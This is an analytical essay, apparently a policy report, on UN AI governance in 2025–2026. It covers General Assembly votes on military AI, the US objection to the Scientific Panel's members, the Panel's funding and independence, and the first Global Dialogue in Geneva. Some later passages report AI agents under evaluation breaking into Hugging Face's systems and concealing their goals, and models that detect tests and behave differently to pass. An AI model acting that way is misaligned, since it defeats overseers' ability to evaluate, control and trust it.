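The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the broadest of the three resolutions, with 63 co-sponsors, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). It asks governments to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and sets up three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico sponsored a new resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons, fundsforNGOs' *Understanding the UN's Groundbreaking Resolution on AI in Nuclear Command Systems* (2025) reports. It demands that humans keep control of those systems.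 Austria also introduced the third resolution, on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). It urges an existing group of government experts in Geneva to finish the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations.

The table lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The committee figures for the first two texts come from Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), and those for the third come from Stop Killer Robots. The full Assembly figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

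| Subject | Committee | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | Voted against in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI in general | 166–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

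(Klare dates the committee's votes on the first two texts to 6 November. But NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) had already reported the result on the nuclear text on 1 November, so the committee must have voted on it earlier.)

The vote on military AI in general shows the clearest change in American policy, because the United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024. In its explanation of vote, the American delegation thanked the sponsors for engaging with it but opposed their text as a step towards centralized control over a critical technology and over "the United States of America's warfighters". It argued that the country was already the "gold standard" for military AI, with the first policy on autonomy in weapons and the first ethical principles for military AI. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament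 Measures and International Security* (2025), delivered on 27 October, also argued that military AI could reduce unintended harm by giving commanders a better picture of events.

This is a strong reaction to three days of informal talks. Later events only weakly support the fear of centralized control. The UN is spending more time on military AI. In October 2026 it launched a new initiative on the subject (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026), and 163 states backed another resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But the Geneva talks on those weapons ended in November with an agreement to keep talking and no firm commitment (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026), so a regime that controls American soldiers is still a long way off.

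The United States, France, the United Kingdom and Russia all voted against the text on human control of nuclear weapons. Of the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers, only China did not vote against it. Mexico and its partners won 118 votes for the text, but very few of those can have come from governments that have nuclear weapons. Even with American support, the text would have lacked the backing of most nuclear-armed governments.

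### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had to appoint the 40 experts the Secretary-General had proposed before the Panel could start work. It did so at an afternoon meeting that lasted 41 minutes. The United Nations' *Assemblée générale* (2026) lists the item as "Appointment of members".

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, requested a recorded vote. AP (2026) reported two reasons she gave beyond the complaint that the UN was exceeding its mandate. The United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and it objected to "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel. She said the administration would work with "like-minded nations" instead.

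The vote was 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Neither Paraguay nor Tunisia gave a reason in the United Nations account of the meeting.

Those numbers add up to 121, so 72 of the UN's 193 members recorded no position. The 117 votes in favor were 98% of the yes and no votes, which decide the outcome, but only 61% of the membership. A critic of the Panel could reasonably point out that more countries, 123, co-sponsored the American AI resolution of 2024.

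Most of the 72 countries that stayed away were probably not quietly siding with the United States. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, which has 134 members, and Cyprus spoke for the EU's 27 members and 15 other countries. Together, the two groups cover more than 170 states, so even if every country outside them stayed away, at least 50 of the 72 belonged to a group that had just spoken up for international AI governance or welcomed the Panel. A group statement doesn't prove that each member agrees with it (Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77), but these statements make a silent protest on that scale hard to believe.

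A more ordinary explanation is that some members were absent. The Assembly voted on the Commonwealth of Independent States in August 2025, the same day it created the Panel, and 59 members recorded no position. Only 16 to 22 were missing from each vote on the three military AI texts, which the Assembly took with dozens of others. Small missions can't staff every meeting, and a short session on appointments is easy to skip. A few states may also have been unable to vote, since members that fall two full years behind on their dues can lose that right. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit.

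The two abstentions and two votes against also overstate the opposition. Ukraine supported the Panel and had joined the Cypriot statement welcoming it. It abstained because its delegate saw a possible conflict of interest in the inclusion of Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI governance who is also a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Since the Assembly was voting on all 40 names at once, Ukraine could not reject him alone. Mexico's delegate regretted that the United States had requested a vote "on the list as a whole", and praised the mix of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development among the 40.

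The UN General Assembly established the Panel in August 2025, and the February vote was on its list of members. If the Assembly had rejected the list, the Panel would still have existed, without members, and the Secretary-General would presumably have had to propose new ones. A subheading on the republished AP story nevertheless says the United States and Paraguay voted against the "establishment" of the Panel. Lovelace herself blurred the distinction by objecting to "the establishment" of the Panel "as currently constituted".

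### Were the American objections to the members sound?

The complaint about selection has some substance. According to AP, Secretary-General António Guterres said the 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, after an independent review by the UN's telecommunications agency, its digital technology office and UNESCO. That account gives the reviewers but not the reasons these 40 were chosen, and governments had already worried about the ambitions of those agencies.

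The worry about authoritarian influence is weaker, though it has some basis. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists two members from China, one from Russia and two from the United States, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. Nine members of other nationalities work at American universities or for American technology companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, so 11 of the 40 members work in American research or business. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines. It is hard to describe this group as controlled by Beijing or Moscow.

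A small minority could still matter, depending on how the Panel makes decisions. If it required unanimity, a single member could block a finding. The August resolution has no rule on this, as the United Kingdom pointed out after the vote. Its delegate urged the Panel's 40 members to "agree between themselves" how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish those procedures. This was more useful than the American demand, because it would protect the Panel against pressure from any government or company, and the members could act on it without going back to the Assembly.

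Other replies focused more on what each government hoped to get from the Panel. Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, said the words of the resolution had come to life and offered to host the first meeting in person. Uruguay regretted the vote and wanted international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", a slightly odd request for a body whose job is to assess scientific evidence, though the Panel could study which kinds of help work. Nobody who replied defended the American position.

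### What the brokers lost and what they kept

The Panel's founding resolution remains a consensus text, but Spain and Costa Rica lost that consensus in practice, because the United States can no longer be counted among the governments that accept the Panel. When the Panel publishes a finding the administration dislikes, American officials can dismiss it as the work of experts they voted against.

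The compromise of June 2025 put all 40 names before the Assembly, which let the United States, like any other government, demand a vote on them. The members' terms end on 11 February 2029, and any government can demand a vote on the next list too.

The consensus was worth less than it would have been a few years earlier, because so many other texts were losing theirs. The First Committee put 49 of its 63 proposals to a recorded vote in autumn 2025. In the Third Committee, which deals with social and human rights questions, the United States refused to negotiate on at least 38 resolutions and voted against them. Human Rights Voices' *U.S. Explanations of Positions on UNGA 80 Third Committee Resolutions* (2025) reproduces the US explanation that it was rejecting a "performative exercise" and not necessarily the causes behind the texts. The February vote fits this wider campaign to narrow the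 UN's work.

The brokers still kept nearly everything they needed for the Panel to begin. All 40 experts took their seats, including the two Americans. The experts serve in a personal capacity, so the Panel has American expertise without the US government's consent. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor. Israel, which had sided with Washington on all three military texts, joined the statement welcoming the Panel, and one of its scientists is a member. Argentina had dissociated from the entire August resolution but neither voted against the members nor abstained. These governments evidently did not think that friendship with the United States required them to oppose a scientific panel. The vote was easy to support, however, because it committed nobody to fund the Panel or act on its findings.

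Nine months later the allies did vote with the United States against a text about the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia had introduced it in the Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, described it as a resolution in support of both bodies. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the committee approved it in late November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway and Switzerland were among those voting against.

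These governments did not share the American view of the UN. The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the EU (which includes Spain and Estonia), said that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing. Mexico voted in favor but asked others to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

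The United States had one partner in February, but in November it was one of 57 states that voted no. The other 56 did so because they disagreed with Russia about who should shape the future of the two bodies, and how soon. An American government friendlier to the UN would not have removed that disagreement. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

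## Paying for the scientific panel without assured UN money

The Panel started work in March 2026 with 40 experts, a report due by July and no budget of its own. Governments had created it without adding money to the UN's regular budget, so it had to rely on staff on loan from UN bodies and on voluntary contributions, which the UN has to make public. The Panel met its deadline, but it depends on a handful of donors and a UN that is short of cash.

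The Assembly sometimes attaches money to a resolution on technology. Its December 2025 review of the information society, for example, came with an estimated $1.4 million, including funding for six posts. So the Panel's lack of secure money was partly a choice governments made in 2025. Spain and Costa Rica probably found it easier to get a text through without a large cost attached. A request for new posts would have gone to the Assembly's budget committee, which tries to settle budgets by consensus, and the United States would have had more leverage there than over the resolution itself.

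### Staff on loan

Most of the panel's secretariat comes from the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO. Guterres named the three at the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence* in early February 2026, and assigned his envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, to coordinate them.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people in its secretariat at the end of its first report. Nine of them, including Gill, work for the digital technology office. UNESCO and the United Nations University lent three each, ITU and the UN human rights office two each, and the industrial development agency and the peacekeeping department one each. Nine of the 21 served as rapporteurs, and three helped with editing and drafting. Two handled fundraising and logistics, which suggests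 how much the Panel has to seek its own funding.

The digital technology office got the coordinating role and the largest group of staff, although governments had been unwilling to give it the work. The lack of a budget may explain this better than ambition does. The Secretary-General could not hire a new team, so he had to use existing UN staff, and few UN offices work on AI every day.

Borrowing staff from UN bodies has a weakness that more goodwill would not remove. These bodies compete for a shrinking pool of donor money, as Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, and a body that lends staff to a prominent Panel can cite this when it seeks funding. As a precaution, the three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the substance and wording of its publications, and to the university only on administrative matters. The Panel describes no such separation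 for the nine rapporteurs, who come from agencies with their own policies on AI.

The panel's total cost is unclear, but we can estimate a rough upper limit for staff. The six posts in the information society review cost at most about $240,000 each, assuming they account for the whole estimate. At that price, 21 full-time staff would cost about $5 million a year. Most of the 21 surely have other duties, so the actual staff cost is probably much lower. Flights, hotels, translation and meeting rooms would be extra.

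### The UN's shortage of cash

Borrowed staff depend on the budgets that pay them. For 2026 the Assembly approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before. Approval allows the UN to spend, but the cash has to come from member states' assessed contributions, and members owed a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025.

In early February 2026, the United States owed the UN's regular budget about $2.2 billion. Roughly $760 million of that was its bill for 2026, based on a 22% share of the budget, the maximum for any country. The rest, more than $1.4 billion, was about nine-tenths of what all members owed from earlier years. The United States paid around $160 million later that month.

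A UN rule makes the shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, the Secretariat must return unspent money to member states as credits towards their future dues, even if it held back spending because some states had never paid. In a letter to governments in late January, Guterres complained that the UN had just been forced to return $227 million it had not collected. He warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash for the regular budget could run out by July, when the Panel was due to present its report to the first Dialogue.

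At the February press conference, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease read out the clause about existing resources, said there were none, and asked how a system without money would support the Panel. Guterres said he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" because the purpose was of global interest. He also expected his letter to persuade member states to pay their dues and change the financial rules. Bryce-Pease then asked why he was confident that the United States would pay. Guterres replied that "obligations are obligations" and that it was not a question of confidence.

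Guterres's answer was legally correct but not much of a financial plan, since he named no donor and no amount. It relied on two different sources of money, dues and gifts. Dues are compulsory, but they were not arriving, and even full payment would not have created a budget for the Panel. Gifts could pay for the Panel directly but were voluntary.

The cash crisis is therefore the part of the problem the United States could do most to solve. If it paid what it owed, the UN could keep more staff and would have less reason to take them away from a new project. The rule on credits would remain, and some countries would still pay late, as China has. Some of the Panel's helpers work for bodies with separate budgets, but that does not fully protect them. UNESCO lent three of the rapporteurs, and the United States is due to leave it at the end of December 2026, ending its contribution.

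### Four donors

The Panel's secretariat thanked four donors in the Panel's report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. It wrote that without their "financial and in-kind contributions", the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities", so existing resources were not enough even for the first few months.

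The Panel did not publish how much each donor gave, or how much of it was money rather than in-kind support such as a venue, staff or services. Spain had offered in February to host the first meeting in person, so part of its contribution may have been hosting.

In February, 117 governments voted for the Panel's members, but by July the Panel had thanked only three governments for funding. Spain is the only one of the four brokers among them. It is harder to expect money from Costa Rica or El Salvador, which mainly contributed their diplomats' time and skill. China is not on the list either, which may have spared the Panel some trouble, since a large Chinese gift would have given American officials a much stronger argument against the Panel than they had in February.

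All three governments are rich American allies. In 2025 the developed countries opposed any route for governments to influence the Panel, which now relies on payments from three of those countries for its work. There is no sign that any of the three has used its payments to influence a finding. But a minister from a poorer country could fairly ask why a plenary of all governments would have threatened the Panel's independence if payments from three of them do not.

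A plenary and donor funding carry different risks. A plenary can give every government a formal right to intervene, whereas a donor to the Panel has no vote on its rules or findings. A donor can still influence a report if the scientists or their staff avoid a subject because they worry about losing next year's gift. Formal rules against instructions do little to prevent this. More donors would help, since the Panel would then depend less on any one of them.

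### What the Panel produced

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and then had about three months to write its report. In that time its members held a three-day in-person plenary and more than 60 virtual meetings, or four to five a week. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue opened. It has 58 pages and 386 references, and covers subjects from the science of AI to jobs, security and child safety.

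This is impressive for experts spread across every region, most of whom also have full-time jobs. It shows that the American vote in February did not stop the Panel from working. The Panel relied mostly on things that cost the UN little, such as published research, video calls and its members' time.

The short deadline and limited means still affected the first report. In June the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI promised in its *FAQ* an "inaugural annual report" for the July Dialogue. It released a preliminary report instead, which the UN (2026) described as initial work ahead of a "first comprehensive report in 2027". The Panel wrote that it had focused on some of the most pressing risks and opportunities and had not tried to cover them all. It planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. At the launch, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the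 executive summary was available in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Translation takes time as well as money, so the missing versions don't prove that the Panel was short of funds, but they matter because it is supposed to give every government the same information.

A second publication, a thematic brief, followed on 21 September. It covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief as an "advance unedited version", published in time for the week when world leaders gather in New York. Oweke had noted in June that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. But they are the quickest way for a Panel with few resources to respond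 to events, so the Panel may come to rely on them.

The comprehensive report will be harder to produce than the first report. It is due at the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, about ten months after the first. The Panel will have had more time than in its first round, but it will also need more consultations, outside reviewers, editors and translators, all of which the UN finds difficult to supply.

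### What donors might buy

A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that the Panel had named its funders, but wrote that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". The report did not state the amounts or conditions of the funding, separate money from in-kind help, or declare the members' own interests. The researchers added that none of this was evidence of capture, by which they meant outside interests taking control of the Panel.

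Donors' names alone don't show how much the panel depends on any one of them. If Germany had paid for one meeting, there would be little cause for concern, but if a single donor had paid for most of the secretariat, readers would want to know what would happen if that donor left. Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing, so the UN's finances are unlikely to explain why they are missing.

Tucker and colleagues also found it awkward that the Panel, whose report warns about the concentration of AI power in a few rich countries and companies, receives funding from three high-income governments and a private fund built on technology wealth. This seems to me less damaging than the missing figures, because rich donors can fund research that criticizes the rich.

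Tech Policy Press, which published the article, is an example. It disclosed that it had received a grant from the Omidyar Network and published the criticism anyway.

The Panel's rules require members to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict, but the report does not include these disclosures. As UN experts on mission, members have also promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. One of them, Maximilian Nickel, leads research at Meta on the alignment and governance of frontier AI, according to the United Nations. The UN presumably wanted him for that expertise, but he may have to assess work in which his employer has a stake.

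Other scientific bodies handle this in different ways. Tucker and colleagues describe three:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

They want the AI Panel to adopt the most open version, which is more than the IPCC asks of climate scientists. The difference is justified because a few companies build the leading AI systems, employ many of the best researchers and produce much of the evidence, so an AI panel will face conflicts of interest more often. Full publication might put off some candidates with shares or consulting contracts, but those are the candidates whose interests readers most need to know about.

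### Independence from governments and from the UN

Tucker and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether governments could filter the Panel's findings as they can with IPCC summaries. The Panel had already answered much of this in its *FAQ*, online in June, which states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The report adds that the Panel had full discretion over the content. Governments do not approve the text, so the process is not directly comparable to the IPCC's line-by-line approval.

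Tucker and colleagues' concern about the secretariat is harder to dismiss. The digital technology office has its own policies to promote, and it also raises money for the Panel, coordinates its staff and handles its press. They call for a firewall between the office and the scientific work. A complete firewall would probably require a separate secretariat, which would need the secure budget that governments declined to provide. In the meantime, the UN could apply the three editors' reporting rule to the rapporteurs as well, and keep the staff who negotiate with donors out of the drafting.

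They also proposed that donors pay into a common pool, so that nobody can match one country's money to a particular report. This is sensible, but they do not discuss how much it depends on the number of donors. Pooling would protect the Panel much better with twenty donors than with four, because with only four, everyone would still know whose money was in the pool, and losing one could leave a large gap in the budget. Some governments also prefer to pay for something they can point to, such as a meeting on their own territory, and might give less to a general fund.

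Another complaint was that the Panel had smoothed over its disagreements. Tucker and colleagues quoted the report as noting that "no member endorses every point", though the report's wording is only that no member "is expected to" do so. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous", but readers cannot tell which findings divided the 40 experts or how many had to agree before a sentence was included. The United Kingdom had asked the members in February to publish procedures for this. The Panel can write them without a larger budget or the Assembly's permission.

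Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much room to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems and too little to the inequalities and harms that existing systems already cause. They noted that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members, but said they did not doubt those members' integrity. If they are right, the emphasis may have little to do with money, because experts tend to think their own subject is important. A Panel with a guaranteed budget would have the same problem unless it explained how it chose its priorities.

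### The September report on conflicts of interest

The dispute intensified on 25 September, four days after the thematic brief. Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times, a British investigative newspaper, that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it had assessed. The article was headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*.

A person has a conflict of interest when they have a reason to favor one side, whether or not they do so. Ties between the Panel and people who funded OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore not prove that anyone had changed a finding, but they would be a reason for the Panel to publish more than its donors' names. Without declarations of interest and the amounts and conditions of donations, outsiders have no good way to judge whether a tie is trivial or serious, and they may assume the worst.

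The thematic brief offers some evidence, but it is mixed. A Panel that wanted to protect OpenAI would have been unlikely to choose this incident for its first brief. The UN's announcement also included two findings that reflect poorly on the company: basic cybersecurity practices were neglected, and current training methods could lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

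But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued in October that the brief was still too lenient on companies. They thought it treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align the model, rather than a failure by the people who built the system, tested it and were supposed to oversee it. They accepted that the brief discussed legal liability but thought it gave far more weight to technical remedies. Their main concerns also included the Panel's "structural opacity".

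The brief's emphasis on the machine's role could reflect its experts' links to AI funders, but it could just as easily reflect a sincere scientific view. Bengio was warning the Security Council about systems that escape human control before the Panel had any members or donors. The brief's wording cannot settle which explanation is right. It would help more if the Panel published how it chose the incident and who, if anyone, stepped aside from the drafting.

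In its September announcement, the UN repeated almost word for word the June assurance that the secretariat does not direct the science and that the UN does not review the findings. The assurance addresses interference by UN officials, but not the questions about donors and members, which made up most of the July criticism.

### How the climate panel survived the loss of American money

The IPCC shows what can happen when a scientific panel that relies on voluntary contributions loses American support. Governments pay into a trust fund that covers the secretariat, meetings and travel for experts from developing countries. The IPCC does not pay the scientists who write its reports.

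The IPCC has lost US funding before. In 2017, the first Trump administration stopped paying the US contribution of about $2 million a year. At the climate conference in Bonn that November, President Emmanuel Macron promised that Europe would make up the difference, and the United Kingdom said it would double its contribution. The IPCC later completed its sixth assessment. The sums were tiny for these governments, which were paying to keep a body whose reports they had used for almost thirty years.

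The second loss has been harder to cover. In 2025 the IPCC spent 6.9 million Swiss francs but received only 3.8 million. It took the other 3.1 million from its reserve, which fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the IPCC.

How long the reserve lasts depends on assumptions about later years. In the first row of the table, later years repeat 2025, and the other rows change one assumption at a time. Amounts are in millions of Swiss francs.

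| Assumption | Yearly income | Yearly spending | Yearly loss | Reserve of 14.7 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year is like 2025 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 years |
| All contributions stop | 0 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 2.1 years |
| Spending rises by a third | 3.8 | 9.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 years |
| Income rises by half | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 12.3 years |

If every year were like 2025, the money would run out in the second half of 2030. The current assessment is due to end in 2029, so the IPCC could probably finish it. The third row may be closer to what will happen, because costs tend to rise when hundreds of authors start meeting to write the main reports. But a single year is weak evidence about income, since governments sometimes pay late or give several years' money at once.

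The comparison between 2017 and 2025 gives little reason to expect middle powers to replace American money whenever it disappears. Several European governments have been cutting aid and spending more on defense. Yet the IPCC's entire spending in 2025 equals only about a quarter of one percent of the UN's regular budget, so Germany or Japan could pay for all of it. The difficulty is getting governments to treat paying for it as their responsibility every year.

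### Why the AI Panel is more exposed

The AI Panel has no known reserve, so losing a large donor might force it to cancel a meeting or delay a report. The IPCC can carry on for years after such a loss while it looks for another donor. A reserve also protects a panel's independence, because a donor's threat to stop paying has little force if the panel has enough money for the next two years.

| | AI Panel | IPCC |
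|---|---|---|
| Reserve | None known | 14.7 million Swiss francs after 2025 |
| Who approves the budget | No body of governments dedicated to the Panel | A plenary of member governments |
| Reports | One a year, plus thematic briefs | An assessment every six or seven years |
| Governments' role in the text | None | They approve the summaries for policymakers |
| Members' interests | Disclosed, but not published in the report | Confidential forms that a committee reviews |

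A funding gap is more dangerous for the AI Panel than for the IPCC because the Panel has a yearly deadline. The IPCC can postpone a meeting and still finish its assessment within the same cycle, but if the AI Panel loses six months, it may have nothing new to present at that year's Dialogue. A delay also makes the report less useful, since reports on AI lose value quickly.

Besides its political role, the IPCC's plenary is where governments examine the accounts, agree on a budget and hear which countries have paid, so a shortfall becomes their shared problem. Spain and Costa Rica dropped the proposed Plenary on AI from the draft resolution in June 2025, which helped keep governments away from the science but also removed the obvious place to ask them for money. The Panel's Co-Chairs can raise the subject when they meet the Assembly, although fundraising is an awkward task for scientists who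 are supposed to be independent of donors.

In some ways the AI Panel is in a better position. It has 40 members instead of hundreds of authors, does most of its work online, and probably costs much less. As far as its list of donors shows, it never received American money, so it has no sudden gap to fill. But this also means that nobody has tested whether other governments would rescue it. In 2017 France and the United Kingdom were adding to a fund that many countries already supported, whereas the Panel has named only four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and one private fund.

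## The first Global Dialogue in Geneva, July 2026

Five days after publishing its preliminary report, the Panel presented it to the governments that had created the Panel at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which El Salvador and Estonia chaired in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, including the United States, and none had to agree to anything. The main official product was a summary that the two Co-Chairs wrote themselves and published weeks later. They listed four areas where views seemed to be converging, all of which governments could accept without changing their policies.

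### Preparing for two days

The Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, are their countries' ambassadors to the UN, and both run small missions. By opening day they had spent 248 days on the preparations, Tammsaar told reporters in the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). Consultations started in January and brought in more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that civil society groups sent the largest share and that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa. The Co-Chairs also asked contributors how to organize the Dialogue and what it could add to the many existing AI meetings, and Aneja and Gupta give them credit for this, though they criticize much else about the event.

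The 2025 resolution gave the Dialogue seven topics, which the Co-Chairs grouped into four themes. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page lists these as AI's opportunities and implications, divides in capacity and access, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The theme on safe AI also covered "interoperability", which here means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical.

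In January 2026, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* warned that the meeting could not be just "two days of scripted national statements". López raised expectations further in April when she told journalists that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

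The Co-Chairs limited national statements to three and a half hours of the two-day meeting. They gave the rest to the Panel, four thematic discussions, companies and civil society groups, and a closing exchange about how existing AI initiatives fit together. According to the program in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the thematic discussions on opportunities and on divides ran at the same time on Monday afternoon, so a country that had sent only one expert had to choose between them.

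Time was still too short. Most governments had three minutes each, heads of state and speakers for groups had five, and the microphones switched off automatically. The United Nations' transcripts, *Setting the Scene* for Monday and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* for Tuesday, show 56 speakers in the governmental segments. The Co-Chairs then had to apologize to governments still waiting for a turn. Those governments could email their statements to be published on the website, and some found a place in the other sessions. The Assembly had allowed the Dialogue no more than two days, as Tammsaar pointed out to reporters, so the shortage of time had nothing to do with Washington.

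### How many people came?

The Co-Chairs gave different attendance figures at different times. At the close, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants from 1,800 organizations and nearly 170 member states. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) gave similar totals in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*. A day later, Tammsaar put the total at 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. In their summary, the Co-Chairs settled on more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organizations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

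The highest figure counts registrations, and some people who register never attend. The Co-Chairs' own count rose by at least 800 after 8 July, presumably because they had better records by the time they wrote the summary. By the summary's figures, about 30 of the UN's 193 members did not send a delegation, so Guterres was exaggerating when he told the audience that 193 nations were stepping through the door together. Every country was invited, which is not the case at most AI summits.

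### What the Panel told the governments

Yoshua Bengio, Maria Ressa and the leaders of the Panel's seven working groups had about an hour to present their findings. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence, so the report contained only the minimum that all 40 members could accept.

Much of that minimum was about control over AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the Panel's figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The amount of software work that AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling them lagged behind.

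Testing is also getting harder. Advanced models can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently to pass, and some benchmarks have lost their value because models memorized the answers during training. Outsiders depend on what developers choose to show them. In some studies of coding agents already in use, attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time.

The presenters were positive about AI built for one defined purpose. In India, an AI system helped screen 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. But it saved people's sight only because a network of clinics already existed to treat those who needed it. Ressa gave a contrasting example from Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia. Machine translation had turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

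The Panel did not predict mass unemployment. Employment had fallen among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, but Danish studies found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The presenters admitted that much of their evidence came from rich countries, large companies and English speakers. Studies of how AI persuades people had measured only short-term effects.

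Very different governments could refer to the report. Speakers from Algeria, Ireland, Luxembourg, Namibia and the United Kingdom welcomed the Panel's work, and Uruguay's representative said it confirmed what developing countries had argued for years. But the American and Chinese speakers did not mention the Panel, although about nine-tenths of the computing power it measured is in their countries.

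### Why the Panel made no recommendations

Bengio told the governments that the report contained no specific policy recommendations and that making policy was their job. Ressa told technology companies that advice on what to do "isn't our mandate". Tanner and colleagues add that the two chairs also avoided recommendations because they thought these would politicize the Panel's role as a source of evidence.

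The chairs had little choice, since the 2025 resolution requires "non-prescriptive" reports. Leaving out recommendations was also sensible, because governments that disagree about regulation can more easily accept the same facts without them, and the United States had already accused the UN of overreach. The disadvantage is that a minister can learn from the report that control methods are inadequate, but not which law or test would help most. The Panel plans a short brief on how well different governance measures work, which could fill some of this gap without recommending any of them.

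In their speeches, the presenters came close to giving advice anyway. One working group leader called for "rapid coordinated international standards", and another said that governance must cover the design of AI systems, not only the content they produce. Bengio called the current path "seriously dangerous", though he made clear this was his own opinion. Most of this followed fairly directly from the evidence, but a government that wanted to call the Panel political could find a reason more easily in these speeches than in the report.

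### The American speech

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science and technology office, which Kratsios directs, spoke for the United States on the second afternoon. Most of the other countries that spoke had sent a minister or someone more senior, so Tanner and colleagues describe the United States as taking part at the "working level". Still, this was slightly more involvement than the previous September, when US officials missed the Dialogue's launch.

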